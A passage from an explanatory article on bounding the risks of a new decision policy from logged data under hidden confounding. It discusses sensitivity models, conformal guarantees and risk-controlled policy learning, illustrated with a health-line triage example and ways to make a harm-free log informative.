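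The figure of 23 comes from a reasonable argument. For the new policy to reach the ceiling, 20 of the 10,000 callers would have to be in danger, meaning that they would enter hospital after self-care advice. At Λ = 23, every caller's odds of getting that advice are at least 4/23, or a chance of about 15%. If the 20 callers in danger each had that minimum chance, the log would show no admissions only about 4% of the time.

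But a system that recognised and referred every caller in danger would produce the same log whether there were 20 such callers or 400. With 400, the new policy would lead to 40 admissions per 1,000, and the analyst would still calculate a breakdown value of 23.

Tan excludes such a system by assuming that any harm possible among the referred callers is also possible among the advised ones. This assumption is called absolute continuity, and any finite Λ implies it. A regulator who accepts Λ = 5 therefore also accepts that the old system sometimes gave self-care advice to callers in danger.

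More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 80,000 self-care calls and no admissions, the breakdown value is about 260. The longer log is much stronger evidence that the absence of admissions wasn't luck, but it doesn't count against a system that refers everyone in danger.

The bound applies to each kind of harm separately, so if a log contains many short hospital stays but no deaths, the worst case for deaths is zero. Tan's linear programme only reweights outcomes that are already in the log, so it can make a recorded harm more common but can't introduce a new one. An AI agent might also cause a kind of harm that nobody thought to record, and then every case in the log counts as free of that harm.

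Comparing decision-makers can sometimes expose the problem. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines Tan's limit with an instrument, such as the nurse on duty. For categorical outcomes, each category's upper bound is the lowest implied by any nurse's log, and its lower bound is the highest. Suppose two nurses each take 100,000 equally ill callers. The first advises self-care for 80,000, none of whom enter hospital, so the upper bound on admissions is zero. The second advises it for 90,000, of whom 50 enter hospital, so the lower bound is at least 0.5 per 1,000. These bounds contradict each other, and even after allowing for sampling error in the first nurse's log, that nurse's Λ would have to be above 60 to reconcile them. The comparison cannot expose the problem if both nurses refer exactly the callers who are in danger.

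### Guarantees about the next case

An average can also hide severe outcomes. Taufiq notes that estimating only the average leaves out the uncertainty in individual outcomes, which is a problem when the aim is to limit risk. Several newer methods therefore bound the chance of a bad outcome in the next case.

Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, look for a loss that a new case will stay below with a stated probability. Under Tan's model, the weight of each logged case can lie anywhere between a low and a high value. For a candidate limit ℓ, they give the low weight to cases with losses up to ℓ and the high weight to cases with larger losses:

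F(ℓ) = (low weights of cases up to ℓ) / (low weights of cases up to ℓ + high weights of cases above ℓ + w)

F(ℓ) is a cautious estimate of the probability that the next loss is at most ℓ. The analyst uses a separate part of the log to estimate the extra term w, an upper limit on the weight of the next case. The method reports the smallest ℓ for which F(ℓ) is high enough, after a small correction for the chance that w is too low.

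Ek and colleagues applied this to the survey of fish eating and blood mercury. For women who eat a lot of fish, the estimated average was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, below a guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But even assuming no hidden confounding, the method could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8, and at Λ = 3 only about 50%. For women who eat little fish, it could certify about 95% at every Λ from 1 to 3.

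In simulated logs with a true Λ of 2, the limits held when the assumed Λ was 2 or 3 but failed when it was 1. When overlap was poor, a log of 1,000 cases could support few strong claims. At Λ = 3, the method could give a useful limit for only just over 60% of new cases.

For a yes-or-no harm, this kind of guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it averages over all possible logs. Suppose a regulator wants a 99.8% chance that the next caller stays out of hospital, which allows 2 admissions per 1,000 callers. A method could wrongly approve a policy with 4 admissions per 1,000 on half of all possible logs and still meet the guarantee, since half of 4 is 2.

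*Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) offers a guarantee of this kind and a stricter one. It uses conformal inference, which sets some cases aside, measures a model's prediction errors on them, and widens the prediction interval until it would cover the required share. To allow for hidden confounding, the method gives badly predicted cases the high weight and well predicted ones the low weight. The stricter version makes the interval wide enough for, say, 95% of possible logs, which limits how often a regulator would approve a bad policy.

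Jin and colleagues ran simulations with 500 to 5,000 calibration cases, values of Λ from 1 to 5, and confounding designed to be close to the worst possible. Their intervals reached the target coverage in every setting, while intervals that ignored the confounding did not. They also studied a programme meant to change students' mindset and calculated a breakdown value for each student. At 90% confidence, 7.2% of students had a value above 2, and a few reached 5. The exact guarantee requires known propensities. With estimated propensities, coverage is only approximate, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) also notes.

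Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, choose a policy and control its risk at the same time. They consider treatments with serious side effects, which harm a patient needlessly if the treatment doesn't work. Their aim is to keep the share of treated patients who don't benefit below a set tolerance:

1. Split the log in two.
2. On one part, learn a range of policies, from very cautious to very permissive, using the highest weights that Λ allows.
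3. On the other part, calculate an upper confidence limit on the risk of each policy.
4. Starting from the most cautious policy, keep going only while the limit stays below the tolerance. Among the policies that pass, choose the one with the best worst-case result for the whole population.

In 1,000 simulated logs of 2,000 cases each, with a true Λ of 2, the method controlled the risk at the promised 90% confidence when the assumed Λ was 2, but not when it was 1. Fewer patients recovered overall under the more cautious policies. Ek and Zachariah also used data on 4,218 American schoolchildren, with small classes as the treatment and a test score above the median as the benefit. The policy put no children in small classes at a low tolerance, some at tolerances of 35% and 40%, and all of them at a high tolerance.

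None of these three methods solves the zero-harm problem. Each assumes that the true weights stay between the low and high values, which again means that every case in danger had some chance of the action. On the health line, they treat a log without admissions like this:

- Ek and colleagues' method would give the 99.8% guarantee up to a Λ of about 25. The term w puts the weight of one case on the worst possible loss, which is a kind of allowance for the unseen. But its size depends on Λ and the length of the log, not on how many callers in danger the old system referred, and it matters less as the log grows.
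- Jin and colleagues' stricter version gives a worst case of zero before sampling error. Their simplest allowance for sampling error would add 15 admissions per 1,000 at Λ = 1, so the policy would fail, but only because the allowance is so crude. With about 460,000 self-care calls and no admissions, the policy would pass. (They used a tighter allowance in their own experiments.)
- Ek and Zachariah's upper limit, at 95% confidence and with the whole log used for the check, gives a breakdown value of 23, as before. With the original 8 admissions, the same limit is 2.04 per 1,000 at Λ = 1, so the policy would fail even without hidden confounding.

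*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends risk control to policies whose choices change the data they produce. Its tests include medical question answering, where the aim was to limit the share of false claims. It addresses the shift in data that a new policy causes, not hidden confounding, so it is more useful once an operator has begun testing the new policy under controlled conditions.

### What would make an empty log informative

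The most direct evidence comes from testing the actions that the old system withheld. Once the software has decided to refer callers, a random draw could give a small share of them self-care advice instead. The admission rate among these callers is a fair estimate of the rate if all referred callers had received that advice, and it doesn't require a Λ.

Such a test can be much smaller than a trial on the whole class. If the log contains no admissions, the policy stays below the ceiling as long as the rate among referred callers is below about 8 per 1,000. About 450 tests without an admission would establish this at 95% confidence overall. If one in five referred callers were in danger, the first admission would come after about five tests on average, and the operator could stop then. Someone would probably want to check on these callers every few hours, but the test would then cover only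 self-care advice with regular checks.

Counting near misses instead of the harm itself reduces sampling error because near misses are more common. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 self-care callers in the original log phoned back within a day because they felt worse, and 8 of these 160 entered hospital. If that one-in-20 ratio always holds, the ceiling of 2 admissions per 1,000 corresponds to 40 repeat calls per 1,000. The upper limit on the logged rate of repeat calls is 22.8 per 1,000, which raises the breakdown value from 1.5 to about 4.8. But the ratio would have to hold for referred callers too. If the software referred people who would have become too ill to phone back, counting repeat calls would make the policy look safer than it is.

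A regulator can also set a floor on the harm rate among cases that did not get the action. The worst case then uses the higher of this floor and Λ times the logged rate. The floor could come from medical studies or from a health line that refers fewer callers. With no admissions in the log and an upper limit of 0.37 per 1,000, the policy fails if the floor is above 8.5 per 1,000 (17 of the 2,000 referred callers), however small Λ is. Cui and Li's model, which exempts some cases from Λ, can also add harm that doesn't depend on the logged rate. If the regulator assumes that every exempted caller would enter hospital, then at Λ = 2 the policy passes only if no more than 15 of the referred callers are exempt. Bonvini and Kennedy's share of confounded cases adds harm in the same way.

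The outcomes of the referred callers can help a regulator decide whether a floor is necessary. Suppose 6 of them entered hospital and none of the 8,000 self-care callers did. If referrals were unrelated to illness and didn't affect admissions, the chance that all 6 would be among the referred callers is 0.2⁶, or less than 1 in 10,000. Some of the 6 may have entered hospital only because a doctor sent them there, so the pattern doesn't prove that the software recognised danger. But it is a good reason not to treat the lack of admissions among self-care callers as evidence of safety until someone has tested the referrals.
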